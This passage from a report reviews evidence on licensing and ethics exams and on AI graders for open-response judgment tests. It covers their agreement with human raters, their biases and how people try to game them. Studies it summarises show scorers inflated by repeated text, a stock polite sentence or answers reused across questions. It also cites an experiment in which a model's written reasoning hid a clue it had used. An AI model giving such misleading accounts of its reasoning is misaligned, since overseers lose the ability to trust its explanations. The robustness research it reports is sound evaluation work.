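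| Part of the exam | Change in rate of upheld complaints when the score is 2 SD lower |
|---|---|
| Clinical exam: communication | +38% |
| Clinical exam: taking histories and examining patients | −2% (not significant) |
| Clinical exam: solving problems | +2% (not significant) |
| Written exam: multiple-choice questions | +25% |
| Written exam: clinical decisions | +51% |

The written questions on clinical decisions, which had the strongest link, covered only the points in a case where doctors tend to make mistakes that harm patients. Examiners marked history-taking with a checklist for each case, and those marks predicted nothing. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that the clinical exam might predict more if it also concentrated on critical steps. The same may be true of a written dilemma. Rewarding the one decision that experienced people get wrong is probably more useful than rewarding a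 complete list of sensible actions, which is also easier to memorise.

These relationships are real, but they are weak predictors for any one doctor. Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication scores had 4.3 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.5 in the top quarter. Even so, at least 72 percent of the bottom quarter had no upheld complaint. Replacing all 853 doctors in that quarter with doctors like the rest would have prevented about 10 percent of complaints. The correlation between communication scores and complaints is only about 0.07, partly because complaints are rare.

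Tamblyn and colleagues also looked for a score below which complaints became much more common, but found none for communication. The complaint rate rose steadily as scores fell, so any pass mark would separate people who differ only slightly. They still recommended a minimum standard, but calculated that the exam would need 10 to 14 communication cases, instead of three or four, to be reliable enough for failing candidates.

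Later Canadian work broadly agrees. *Doctor scores on national qualifying examinations predict quality of care* (Wenghofer, Klass and colleagues, 2009) linked scores to peer assessments of doctors' practice. *Do Canadian Medical Licensing Exam Scores Correlate with Physicians' Future Performance* (2024) covered 539 family doctors in Alberta who took the exams between 2014 and 2018. Doctors who scored 100 points (1 SD) lower on their first attempt at the written exam had about 60 percent higher odds of a complaint that the regulator did not dismiss, although the study's figure of 0.6 percent per point compounds to about 80 percent.

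Scores on the clinical exam did not predict complaints in Alberta. This does not strongly contradict the findings of Tamblyn and colleagues, because they found only a weak link between the overall clinical score and complaints, and the Alberta study did not use the communication marks separately. Only 38 doctors in the Alberta study had a complaint, yet the analysis fitted eight predictors and used a loose threshold for significance (p < 0.1).

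Neither study recorded how the doctors had prepared for their exams. The studies show that licensing scores predict later practice to some extent, but not whether they do so as well for coached doctors as for uncoached ones.

### The candidates missing from the data

All of these studies lack outcome data for the lowest scorers. Someone who never passes a licensing exam never treats patients, so she has no complaints to count. Researchers can compare excellent candidates with adequate ones, but they can rarely compare either group with the people the exam kept out.

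Measuring later performance only among admitted candidates makes a good exam look weak. Suppose scores correlate at 0.50 with later performance among all candidates, but only the top 30 percent get in. The SD of their scores is about half the original, which lowers the correlation to 0.28. In the Belgian data, the SD of SJT scores was 3.52 among all candidates and 2.88 among those with grades. The spread shrank less there because the exam also tested science and reasoning.

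The usual correction for having grades only from admitted students raised the SJT's validity from 0.169 to 0.203, but it assumes that the SJT alone decided who got in. Other parts of the selection process also counted, so applicants with poor SJT scores could get in only by doing well on those parts. Students who are strong in science may also get good grades in a communication course, which would further hide the SJT's real value. Stemig and colleagues had no data on the other parts, so they could not make the fuller correction.

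The absence of data on candidates who failed also distorts comparisons between coached and uncoached candidates who passed. In the earlier pass-mark example, a course raises scores by 0.5 SD, and uncoached candidates who pass average 0.91 SD above the mean in competence.

| What the course improves | Average competence of coached passers | Apparent benefit | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-specific skill only | 0.64 | −0.27 | 0 |
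| Competence only | 1.26 | 0.35 | 0.63 |

In both cases the comparison makes the course look about 0.27 SD worse than it is, because the coached group includes borderline people whose uncoached counterparts failed and are missing from the data. A researcher who saw coached professionals perform worse might conclude that the course had harmed them. With a test as weakly predictive as the Belgian SJT, the distortion is only about 0.07 SD, but the full benefit that Stemig and colleagues were looking for was hardly larger.

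The Canadian doctors are a partial exception, because the clinical exam was new when they took it. Of the 3,424 doctors, 230 failed at the first attempt, and 52 of these never passed but got licences anyway during the transition. According to the Medical Council of Canada (2009), clinical scores among the doctors who entered practice spanned seven SDs. Comparing the complaint rate of the 52 with that of doctors who had narrowly passed would be a rare direct check on a pass mark. At ordinary rates, though, the 52 would have had only 10 to 15 upheld complaints in total, too few to support a firm conclusion.

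Tamblyn and colleagues could not match 8.6 percent of the people who sat the exam to any registry. The unmatched candidates' clinical scores averaged 437, compared with 518 for the rest, and almost 16 percent of them had not passed, compared with fewer than 2 percent of the others. Some had presumably left the country or the profession. If the low scorers who stayed in practice were the more capable ones, the true link between scores and complaints is stronger than the published figure.

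### Ethics knowledge and misconduct

Most of the outcomes so far are only loosely about ethics. The Belgian grades came from further exams and exercises, so they show whether a skill carried over from one assessed performance to another. The Canadian complaints were mostly about communication and quality of care. Only 45 of the 696 upheld complaints concerned professionalism, a category that included conflicts of interest and advertising. A doctor can know the rules on conflicts of interest and still break them, and such breaches would barely affect a complaint rate made up mainly of other problems.

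In *Can ethics be taught?*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) studied misconduct among American investment advisers. To qualify, many advisers take an exam that covers technical material as well as rules and ethics, including the duty to put the client's interests before their own. In 2010 the exam's designers shifted some of its coverage from rules and ethics to technical topics. The researchers compared advisers who had passed the older version with advisers who had passed the newer one, matching them on employer, location and year. Those who had passed the older version, which covered more ethics, were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct.

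Everyone in this comparison had passed the exam, so screening does not explain the difference unless the two versions attracted or admitted different kinds of people. Kowaleski and colleagues think that neither selection nor greater knowledge of the rules is the whole explanation. They conclude that the exam changed advisers' views of what conduct is acceptable. Sutherland told MIT Sloan that ethics training can make people value their reputation more and feel worse about misconduct.

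If that is right, candidates who were only trying to pass an exam became more honest by studying for it. This is much more encouraging than the experiments with integrity tests, where a few tips on answering raised scores but could hardly have made anyone more honest. The results probably differ because advisers had to study the rules that govern their work, and there was no obvious way to pass the ethics questions without doing so. Rosenfeld and colleagues expected this when they argued that licensing tests are harder to game if their content closely matches the job.

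Advisers who passed before 2010 started their careers at a different time from those who passed later, so other changes affecting newcomers in those years could account for part of the gap. Misconduct records also leave out whatever clients and employers never noticed. An adviser who knows the rules well may be better at staying just inside them while still serving her client badly. The study compared two versions of an exam, not high scorers with low scorers, so it is not evidence that advisers with higher ethics marks are more honest.

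## Studies comparing AI graders with human raters

The exams in those follow-up studies were all marked with answer keys or by human examiners, and researchers have much less evidence of that kind for AI graders. At Google, Globerson, Keeling and colleagues built an AI-scored test of teamwork, described in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026). They think reports from managers or teachers would be perhaps the most compelling check on its scores, but largely impractical to collect. Researchers usually check instead whether an AI grader gives an answer the same mark that a trained person would, which is easier.

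### How an AI grader produces a score

The simplest way for an examiner to grade with AI is to give a language model the dilemma, the marking criteria and the candidate's answer in a single prompt and ask for a score. This takes minutes to set up and doesn't require training on earlier answers. But the examiner can't see which qualities of the answer produced the score or how much each one counted.

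The alternative is to ask the model narrower questions and calculate the final score with a formula. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) describes such a grader, which Acuity Insights, the company behind Casper, built for a different test. That test has 30 open questions and mainly gives students feedback on their skills, so less depends on the result than with Casper.

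The designers of an AI grader begin by choosing the features that matter in an answer. In *Evaluating factors that impact scoring an open response situational judgment test*, Iqbal, Ivan and colleagues (2025) drew up a list of features for the Casper test from past answers. They then tested the list on 160 more answers and asked 23 raters to think aloud as they marked. Two of the features are how well the writer justifies a course of action and how many people's perspectives she considers.

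A language model then reads each answer and picks a level for every feature, such as "superficial justification" or "clear and compelling justification". Regression, a standard statistical method, turns the levels into a score. The designers supply answers that human raters have already scored, and the regression finds the weights that bring the formula closest to the human scores. Suppose it arrives at this formula for a nine-point scale:

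score = 1 + 1.5 × justification + 1 × perspectives

Walsh and Ivan trained their grader on 26,571 answers by 910 students, which human raters had scored from 1 to 5. They report that it performs about as well as the raters.

A regression should be tested on data that was not used to fit it, so Globerson and colleagues fitted theirs to every conversation but one, predicted the score of the one left out, and repeated this for each conversation. Because language models can give the same text different ratings, they had theirs rate each remark 20 times and generally kept the most common level.

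Their test is also unusual because participants have to handle a conflict instead of describing how they would, although only in a chat with software. Each participant spends 30 minutes on a task with AI teammates, and one language model writes all the teammates' lines. The model can start a disagreement and keep it going until the participant has shown how she deals with it.

With a formula, unlike a single prompt, the examiner can inspect the weights and remove a feature she considers irrelevant, but she still can't see why the language model called a justification "compelling". Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exam regulator Ofqual, notes that even experts cannot fully interpret how language models arrive at marks. Williamson also warns that a system trained on human marks can learn the markers' biases. If past raters favoured answers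 that sounded confident, the regression will give more weight to any feature that tends to go with confidence.

### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they do no better than chance. In the Casper feature study by Walsh and colleagues, two researchers checked 162 answers for disregard of somebody's legitimate concerns. One flagged 10 answers and the other flagged 8. The published figures imply that both flagged 6 of the same answers, so they agreed on 156 of the 162, or 96.3 percent. But since both rarely flagged anything, they would have agreed on 89.5 percent by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.963 − 0.895) / (1 − 0.895), or 0.65.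 A grader that never flagged anything would agree with the first researcher on 94 percent of the answers and have a kappa of 0.

When a feature is scored on several ordered levels, researchers normally measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a two-level disagreement four times as heavily as a one-level disagreement. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of earlier studies, follows a common convention that calls values of 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 good and anything higher very good. It found that agreement between models and people could vary greatly even within one study.

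### Seven features of Casper answers

Walsh and colleagues tested whether language models could identify seven of the features in typed Casper answers. They used five models that were current in 2025: GPT-4o mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Llama 4 Maverick from Meta, and DeepSeek-R1. The prompt contained the situation, the questions, the candidate's answers, and a description of one feature and its possible levels. Later, they gave o4-mini a fuller description of each level.

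| Feature of the answer | Kappa between the two researchers | Best model, bare prompt | o4-mini, levels described in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps the social and emotional complexity | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Justifies the course of action | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Considers several perspectives | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Disregards someone's concerns | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Offers insightful or creative arguments | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
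| Is vague or unclear | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Says more information is needed | 0.64 | 0.66 | not tested |

On six of the seven features, the best model agreed with the researchers much less than they agreed with each other. Part of the disagreement came from where the models set the thresholds between levels. With the bare prompt, o4-mini flagged 36 answers for disregarding someone's concerns, while the two researchers flagged 10 and 8. Even if those 36 had included every answer that either researcher flagged, its average kappa would have been only about 0.34. Its actual kappa was 0.17, and fuller descriptions of the levels raised it to 0.38.

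The same model also rarely used the ends of the scale. It rated the justification "clear and compelling" in one answer out of 162, while the researchers gave that rating to 36 and 23. It never used "no justification", which they used 10 and 9 times. A regression can stretch a compressed scale, but it can't separate an excellent answer from a decent one if the model gave both the same rating.

The models did best at detecting whether the writer says that more information is needed. Even GPT-4o mini, which did worst overall, agreed with the researchers on this feature slightly more than the researchers agreed with each other. Writers often use a stock phrase for it, and seven answers contained the words "gather more information". One researcher counted all seven as admitting that there was too little information to decide, the other counted four, and GPT-4o mini counted six. Walsh and colleagues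 suggest that a simple keyword search might be enough to detect this feature.

Good agreement on this feature is not very reassuring, because a candidate can produce the phrase without noticing what is missing. The researcher who accepted only four of the seven presumably wanted more than the phrase. The weekend course in the deadline example told candidates to admit what they did not yet know, and a grader that looks for this feature would probably reward them for following that advice by rote.

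The way the researchers chose answers may also have raised the kappas. For at least half of the sample, they picked equal numbers of answers with each score from 1 to 9. In a live test, where scores average about 5, very good and very bad answers are probably rarer, and middling answers are harder to tell apart. On the other hand, all five models are now well behind the best ones. Walsh and Ivan's newer grader uses GPT-5 models, but they compare only its overall scores with human scores and do not report agreement on each feature.

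### Ethics essays

In *Evaluating Copilot as an Essay Rater*, Liu, Hathcoat and colleagues used Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, to grade 100 student essays on ethical reasoning. The marking criteria came from a framework of eight questions about matters such as fairness, rights and outcomes. Copilot was no harsher or more lenient than the human raters and used the scale consistently, but its agreement with them varied by criterion. It also tended to give too much credit to emotional stories, so a student could gain marks for a moving account of a family quarrel over a dying grandparent's treatment without weighing the arguments on either side. Liu and colleagues recommend using Copilot alongside human raters, not in place of them.

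Agreement also depends heavily on the prompt. In *Aligning AI and Human Judgment*, Wang, Hathcoat and colleagues (2026) tested four prompts with a later version of Copilot that runs on GPT-5. They used 100 essays, already scored by trained raters, in which students at an American university discuss dilemmas they have faced. A prompt with only the criteria and instructions gave the least consistent scores. Adding sample essays helped, but the results then depended on which samples the researchers chose. Asking the model to compare several assessments of the essay before choosing a score helped further. The best prompt made the model propose a score, check its reasoning against the criteria and revise the score if the two did not match.

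Wang and colleagues report only how the four prompts ranked, not their kappas, and they compared them all on the same essays. The top prompt may therefore have come first partly by chance, but the result fits Walsh and colleagues' finding that detailed instructions usually help. It also means that two exam boards could use the same model and marking criteria and still give a candidate different scores.

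### When human raters disagree

*Using Pretrained Large Language Models for AI-Driven Assessment in Medical Education* (Cole, Duncan and Cole, 2025) found that an AI grader agreed with each of two human reviewers more than the reviewers agreed with each other. The study used 165 answers from a military medical ethics course to questions about moral injury, the lasting distress that can follow from doing or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the marking criteria from six articles on the subject, and the researchers judged the criteria to be good. Three models then scored the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with agreement of 0.77 with one reviewer and 0.68 with the other, compared with 0.57 between the two reviewers.

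This can happen because human marks contain errors that differ from person to person. Suppose the figures behave like correlations and the three sets of marks have only one element in common. The correlation between any two sets is then the product of their correlations with that element. The three figures therefore imply that the common element correlates at 0.96 with GPT-4o's marks and at 0.80 and 0.71 with the reviewers' marks. Under these assumptions, GPT-4o measured what the reviewers had in common more accurately than either reviewer did.

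The common element could be an understanding of moral injury, the length of the answer or the quality of the prose, and the calculation does not show which. The 0.77 and 0.68 come from the best of three models, so they probably overstate its performance a little.

Low agreement between people also makes it easier for an AI grader to look as good as a human rater. In Globerson and colleagues' test of teamwork, two experts marked how participants managed conflict and organised the project. After several rounds of training, the kappas between the two experts were still only 0.45 to 0.64, and the AI grader's agreement with them was similar. That is reasonable for feedback but low for an exam that decides whether someone may practise a profession. When two experts disagree this often, the exam board needs more experts or clearer criteria, because an AI grader that copies one expert's marks does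 not resolve the disagreement.

Scores that combine many small judgments agree more closely with human ratings because some of the errors cancel out. In another part of the same project, 280 high school students designed a news segment based on a short story. The researchers used 100 entries to refine the prompt and the marking criteria, and the other 180 to test the grader. The grader's kappa with the human experts was 0.66 on single items, and its correlation with them was 0.88 on total scores.

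A larger comparison on ordinary university work was less favourable. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that researchers tested three leading systems, including the versions of Claude and ChatGPT current in April 2026, on more than 750 undergraduate essays. The systems gave the same degree class as the human markers only about half the time and often misjudged the best and worst essays. The researchers concluded that AI rewards style over substance. Newer models may do better, but Walsh and colleagues found the same weakness at both ends of the scale in o4-mini a year earlier.

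### Harsh and lenient graders

The choice of model also affects how high the scores are. Barney, Wind and Krishna (2026), in *Using large language models to evaluate ethical persuasion text*, studied how models rate attempts to persuade people honestly. GPT-4 wrote 422 of the texts at set levels, from extremely unethical to extremely ethical. Another 54 came from people, including presidents and chief executives. Three older models, GPT-3.5, WizardLM and Guanaco, rated the texts using hundreds of different prompts.

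The prompts asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but the models did not use the ten levels reliably, so the researchers merged them into four. On the four-point scale, GPT-3.5's marks averaged 2.13 and WizardLM's averaged 2.90. By the study's statistical model, the odds of a text getting the higher of two neighbouring marks were about three times as high with WizardLM as with GPT-3.5. Human raters did not mark the texts, so the study can't show which model was closer to the right standard.

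One of the prompts scored ethical persuasion by counting words such as "we" and "our", from 1 for a text with none to 10 for a text saturated with them. Barney and colleagues removed prompts whose results did not fit their statistical model, but that check shows only whether a prompt ranks the texts much as the other prompts do. If ethical speakers say "we" more often, a prompt that only counts pronouns could pass.

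The difference in severity matters most when there is a pass mark, and the usual measures of agreement barely register it. If two sets of scores have the same spread, weighted kappa is approximately

κ = 2r / (2 + b²)

where r is the correlation between the two sets and b is the gap between their averages in SDs. Suppose that an AI grader's scores correlate at 0.88 with human scores but average 0.3 SD lower. Kappa is then 0.84, which still counts as very good. But if scores follow a bell curve and 31 percent of candidates pass with human raters, only 21 percent pass with the AI grader.

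A regression fitted to human scores removes the gap between the average AI and human scores, which is one reason to prefer it to a single prompt. However, its scores are less spread out than the human scores. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.6 and nobody corrects the spread, only 20 percent of candidates reach a pass mark with the grader that 31 percent reach with human raters. An exam board therefore has to compare pass rates as well as kappas, and repeat the comparison whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

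### What agreement cannot show

Two raters can give the same mark for different reasons. Morley and Walland (2025) make this point about human examiners in *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking*, but argue that examiners' explanations of their marks deserve more trust than a language model's. Examiners are trained, share standards with colleagues and have to account for their marks. A language model asked why it gave a mark will probably produce a plausible explanation that may not be accurate. Morley and Walland cite an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave a model questions with a clue to the answer. On one set of questions, the model's written reasoning mentioned the clue in only about 30 percent of the cases where it had used the clue.

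Human raters may not know exactly why they liked an answer either. Iqbal and colleagues looked for irrelevant influences on Casper scores, such as how smoothly an answer reads and whether it contains phrases from unofficial preparation websites, like a promise to approach a colleague privately and without confrontation. Their results were mixed. They also cite research by Condor in which the length and wording of written answers helped predict human marks even on a mathematics test.

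Human marks are a weaker standard if raters give a little extra credit to smooth answers, because an AI grader that does the same will agree with them more closely and look more accurate. Validating the grader against other raters with the same habit would not expose the problem.

Tests on simulated candidates have a related weakness. Globerson and colleagues prompted Gemini to simulate a participant at a set level, such as level 3 in conflict resolution, and then checked whether their grader gave the same score. The simulation and the grader used the same marking criteria and models from the same family. A good match shows that the grader can recognise Gemini's simulation of a level 3 participant, which may not resemble a real participant at that level.

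The largest gap in these studies is how candidates will adapt to AI grading. The Casper candidates in the feature study wrote their answers for human raters, as did any coaches who prepared them. A feature such as naming everyone affected may accompany good reasoning in those answers but stop doing so once coaches teach it. The kappa in the technical report, calculated from the old answers, would not reflect that change.

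Researchers can anticipate some effects of coaching by altering answers and rescoring them, as Walsh and Ivan did, but candidates and their coaches will try things that researchers have not thought of. An exam board would need to keep sampling new answers after the AI grader goes into use and have people mark them without seeing its scores. Human raters might overrate the same coached answers, so the board would also need evidence from outside the test.

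### Machine scoring in live exams

Computers scored professional exams long before language models existed. In 1997 the US licensing exam for architects began asking candidates to draw solutions to design problems on a computer, and software checked the drawings against rules. Two years later the US medical licensing exam added simulated cases, in which candidates order tests and treatments while the patient's condition changes. The software scores their actions with weights based on doctors' ratings of earlier performances, much like the regression in a modern AI grader. From 2004 to 2023 the US accountants' exam included short writing tasks, and software scored most of them.

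The architects' and doctors' exams scored what candidates did, so fluent writing could not raise their scores. The accountants' exam was closer to an AI-graded dilemma, but it tested whether candidates could write a clear business document, so good prose was part of the construct.

*CRASE5 for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026) describes how ACT introduced its own scoring software for the essay in its college admission test. In October 2022 the software replaced one of the two human raters in international sittings, and later did the same in other versions of the test. At first, people settled any disagreement between the software and the remaining rater. ACT then announced that the software would be the only rater in national testing from April 2026. With only one score per essay, there is no longer a routine comparison that could reveal an odd result.

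Human raters still score Casper. Acuity Insights says that a different trained person rates each scenario, so that a good first impression can't influence later marks. The company averages these ratings. But its researchers intended the feature study as groundwork for scoring Casper automatically, and the company already has a complete grader for its lower-stakes test. If Casper switches to automated scoring, agreement with its current raters will probably be a large part of the case for the change.

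In September 2023 Ofqual told the organisations that award regulated qualifications in England that AI may not be the sole marker of a student's work. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains that Ofqual's rules define an assessor as "a person", so software does not qualify. Ofqual (2024) gave further reasons, including possible bias, errors and a lack of transparency about how a system reaches its marks. The rule still allows AI to check or complement human marking.

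In a working paper, Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for AI marking under the right conditions, but finds no general case for it in high-stakes exams. Evidence to justify AI marking would have to come from the particular qualification, its candidates and its types of question, and agreement with human marks would not be enough. By this standard, a good result on military ethics answers would not support using the same model to certify nurses.

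The rule was still in place in mid-2026. In *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, Dyson (2026) reports that Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, said AI had great potential to make the exam system more efficient but was "not actually as good as you might think" at marking. Ofqual published an update to its policy on 16 July. Its notice, passed on by the British Association of Teachers of the Deaf in *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, says that the regulatory approach "remains the same".

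Ofqual regulates school exams and many vocational qualifications in England, including some that people need to practise a trade. The United States has no national exam regulator, so ACT could decide for itself to drop its human raters, and American licensing boards would largely have to make their own rules too.

Even in England, it is not settled how much human involvement is enough. Williamson describes several possibilities, from a human second marker for every answer to experts who only monitor the statistics. The order of marking could also matter, because an examiner who sees the AI grader's score before marking an answer may simply accept it, a form of automation bias, instead of providing an independent check.

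## Attempts to raise AI scores without better answers

Before ETS began scoring GRE essays with its e-rater software in 2008, it tested the software on essays written to fool it, unlike those in the agreement studies. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2002), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited people to write such essays, and 27 took part, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing specialists. The researchers told them how e-rater worked, including which cue words it looked for, and asked for some essays that it would score too high and others that it would score too low. Two trained readers scored the same essays.

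*The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, edited by Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), includes the researchers' own summary. Of the 30 essays written to get too high a score from e-rater, 26 did, and eight of those scored at least two points above the readers' marks on a six-point scale. Repeating the same paragraphs several times worked best. Some writers also succeeded with rambling or illogical essays that used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. Attempts to get too low a score succeeded less often, in 10 of 24 cases.

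On these essays the two readers' marks correlated at 0.82, while e-rater's marks correlated with theirs at only about 0.4. In a later study of ordinary GRE essays, e-rater's marks correlated with a human rater's at 0.76 to 0.79, about as well as a second human rater's did. That study used a newer version of e-rater, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, high agreement on ordinary essays is a poor guide to how well a scorer handles essays written to exploit it.

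ETS responded with filters that send repetitive essays to human readers. For the GRE, it also decided to use e-rater only to check human marks. The human mark stands unless e-rater's mark is too far from it, in which case a second person reads the essay. One reason was that e-rater marked essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human raters did, though there was no such gap for Taiwan. Later research suggested that e-rater gives too much credit for length and penalizes grammatical errors too little. Preparation courses that taught candidates to write at length could produce such a gap, but the studies did not test this.

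Repeating an essay's text still raised scores on a newer type of scorer. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, trained DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, on about 15,500 school essays that people had marked from 1 to 6. On new essays, its agreement with human marks was very good (kappa 0.87). But when the researchers pasted a second copy of each essay below the first, the average score rose by 0.93 points, and a third copy raised the total gain to 1.28. Doubling gave nearly 80 percent of essays at least one extra point. Essays that people had given a 3 or a 4 gained the most, and a pass mark would often lie in that range.

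More elaborate tricks didn't raise scores. Adding ten words typical of high-scoring essays to the end lowered the average score by 0.09, and adding three impressive but meaningless sentences lowered it by 0.05. Shuffling the blocks of text in an essay also made almost no difference (−0.06). For an ethics essay, this is almost as worrying as the repetition result, because a scorer insensitive to order can't detect whether the conclusion follows from the argument. However, Ravindran and Choi tested only one model, and simple software can detect a duplicated essay.

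### Altering the answers to a judgment test

Walsh and Ivan tried repetition and several other tricks on the feature-based grader for Acuity Insights' 30-question skills test. They chose 545 answers by 318 students that covered the range from worst to best fairly evenly. They then applied each trick separately to all the answers and had the grader score them again.

| Change to the answers | Average score (1 to 5) | Effect (d) |
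|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence added to name the competency tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Restatement of the scenario added | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Polite stock sentence added | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Random errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Random errors in 40% of characters | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Reworded to a third-grade reading level | 2.89 | −0.19 |
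| Reworded to a first-year college reading level | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Moved to another question on the same competency | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Moved to a question on a different competency | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Padding answers by restating the scenario made them 77 percent longer but did not change the average score, and repeating the whole answer lowered it. Ravindran and Choi got a different result, probably because their scorer was designed differently. It learned directly from marked essays, and better writers tend to write more, so it could learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Acuity's designers chose the features themselves, so they could leave length out.

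Spelling errors hardly affected the AI scores until they altered more than about 30 percent of characters, when a person can barely read the text. This helps slow typists with excellent judgment, who might lose marks with human raters. Walsh and Ivan cite earlier research in which human raters scored texts with and without spelling errors very differently.

They also conclude that the sophistication of the writing has little effect on the grader's scores. In one example, an answer about a group project scored 4.6 both before and after a language model reworded it in short, childlike sentences. Across all the answers, though, the average score rose fairly steadily with reading level, from 2.89 for the simplest versions to 3.22 for the most complex, a gap of almost 0.3 SD between answers that were supposed to have the same meaning. Some of the gap may be fair, since the simplest versions were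 also shorter and could have lost some content. But it is about twice the gain from the stock sentence, and a candidate who learns to write formally would benefit on every question.

The stock sentence was "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner." Candidates often use such phrases in open-response SJTs. The sentence's effect of 0.16 SD is small for a single answer, but a candidate's result is typically an average over many answers, and averages vary less between people than single answers do. If any two answers by the same person correlate at 0.2, the SD of a 30-answer average is a little under half the SD of one answer, so a candidate who added the sentence to every answer would gain about 0.34 SD on the test. If everyone did so on a test with a 31 percent pass rate, about 44 percent would pass.

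When Walsh and Ivan added the sentence, the spread of scores fell from 1.17 to 1.02, so weak answers probably gained more than strong ones. That would be a problem for an exam with a pass mark, since candidates just below the mark have the most to gain. The researchers note that the sentence is not wholly irrelevant, because being respectful is part of handling a conflict well. However, adding it to an answer that contains nothing else about the conflict takes no judgment.

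Scores start at 1, and answers to their own questions earned an average of 2.11 points above that minimum. Answers moved to another question on the same competency still earned 1.38 points above it, about two-thirds as much, and answers moved to a question on a different competency earned 0.69, about a third. The grader therefore gives a fair amount of credit for general talk about collaboration, even when it concerns a different group with a different problem. A candidate could memorise one good answer about collaboration, use it whenever that competency came up and collect perhaps two-thirds of the credit it would earn in its proper place, without reading the question.

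Some of that credit may be deserved, because two questions about collaboration can be similar enough for one answer to partly fit both. The grader gave the minimum score to 35 percent of answers moved to a question about a different competency, but to only 13 percent of those moved within the same competency. Walsh and Ivan did not have people score the misplaced answers, so there are no human scores to compare with the grader's.

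Both researchers work for Acuity Insights. They studied the effect of one stock sentence on one grader, in a test where students had little to gain by cheating, and they acknowledge that other phrases, or several together, might have larger effects. Their alterations were also mechanical, and nobody in the study was trying to find out what the grader rewards. A coach with a financial interest would try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that worked.

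### When a language model judges on its own

Acuity's formula limits what the language model can reward. An examiner who simply gives a model the criteria and asks it to judge an answer has no such protection. Much of the evidence on that approach comes from studies in which a model chooses the better of two texts.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models judge summaries of 200 newspaper articles. The longer summary won 74 percent of the decided comparisons, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. When the researchers held all the summaries to about a tenth of the article's length, the longer one won 57 percent. A longer summary may be better, and no people judged these summaries, so the 74 percent can't be attributed to bias alone.

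When Zarei and colleagues showed an AI judge the same two summaries of equal length in the opposite order, the verdict changed in 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the model and the layout of the prompt. Allowing ties and having the judge assess each criterion before deciding reduced this inconsistency by 44 to 65 percent. A candidate can't control the order, but an examiner who ranks essays by comparing them in pairs would need to run every comparison in both orders.

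On most criteria in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), most of the twelve AI judges chose longer answers more often than human raters did. But this bias varies widely between models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), which padded answers with filler, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured the padded version (+0.44 and +0.40, where 0 means no preference). GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter version at −0.12. All five models in the study usually chose the longer answer when it was more complete, as they should.

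*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 language model judges on a standard set of chatbot questions, but warns against assuming that the result holds for other tasks or criteria. An exam board therefore has to test its own grader by padding real answers to its own questions and checking whether the scores change.

Text written by a language model may have a bigger advantage than long text. Laurito and colleagues had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a model. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. The models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the model, whereas human judges chose them 36 percent of the time. The gap between models and people was 26 to 59 percentage points across the comparisons.

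Models did not noticeably favour their own writing over that of other models. The estimated bonus for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points and could have been due to chance, although the data could not rule out a bonus of up to about 4 points. If the same is true of graders, a candidate who learns to write like one chatbot will probably also be favoured by a grader built on a different model.

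The models in that experiment are old, and choosing a product is very different from judging an ethical argument. An earlier study by Tan and colleagues, which Żatuchin also reanalysed, may be closer in one respect. Four models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one that a model had written, and they relied on their own passages about 15 points more than on other models' passages. Their own passages also restated what the model would have answered anyway, so agreement can't be separated from self-preference. Answers to a dilemma also contain opinions, and a model asked to write one would presumably recommend the action that a grader built on the same model considers right.

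Evidence from other tasks suggests that style accounts for much of AI models' preference for AI-written text. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), models scored stories without knowing who had written them and strongly favoured the AI-written ones, a preference that did not match human judgments. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues removed style as a factor by having ten models judge sets of story requirements that models had picked from a shared list. When nothing indicated which model had made each selection, the models showed no preference for their own.

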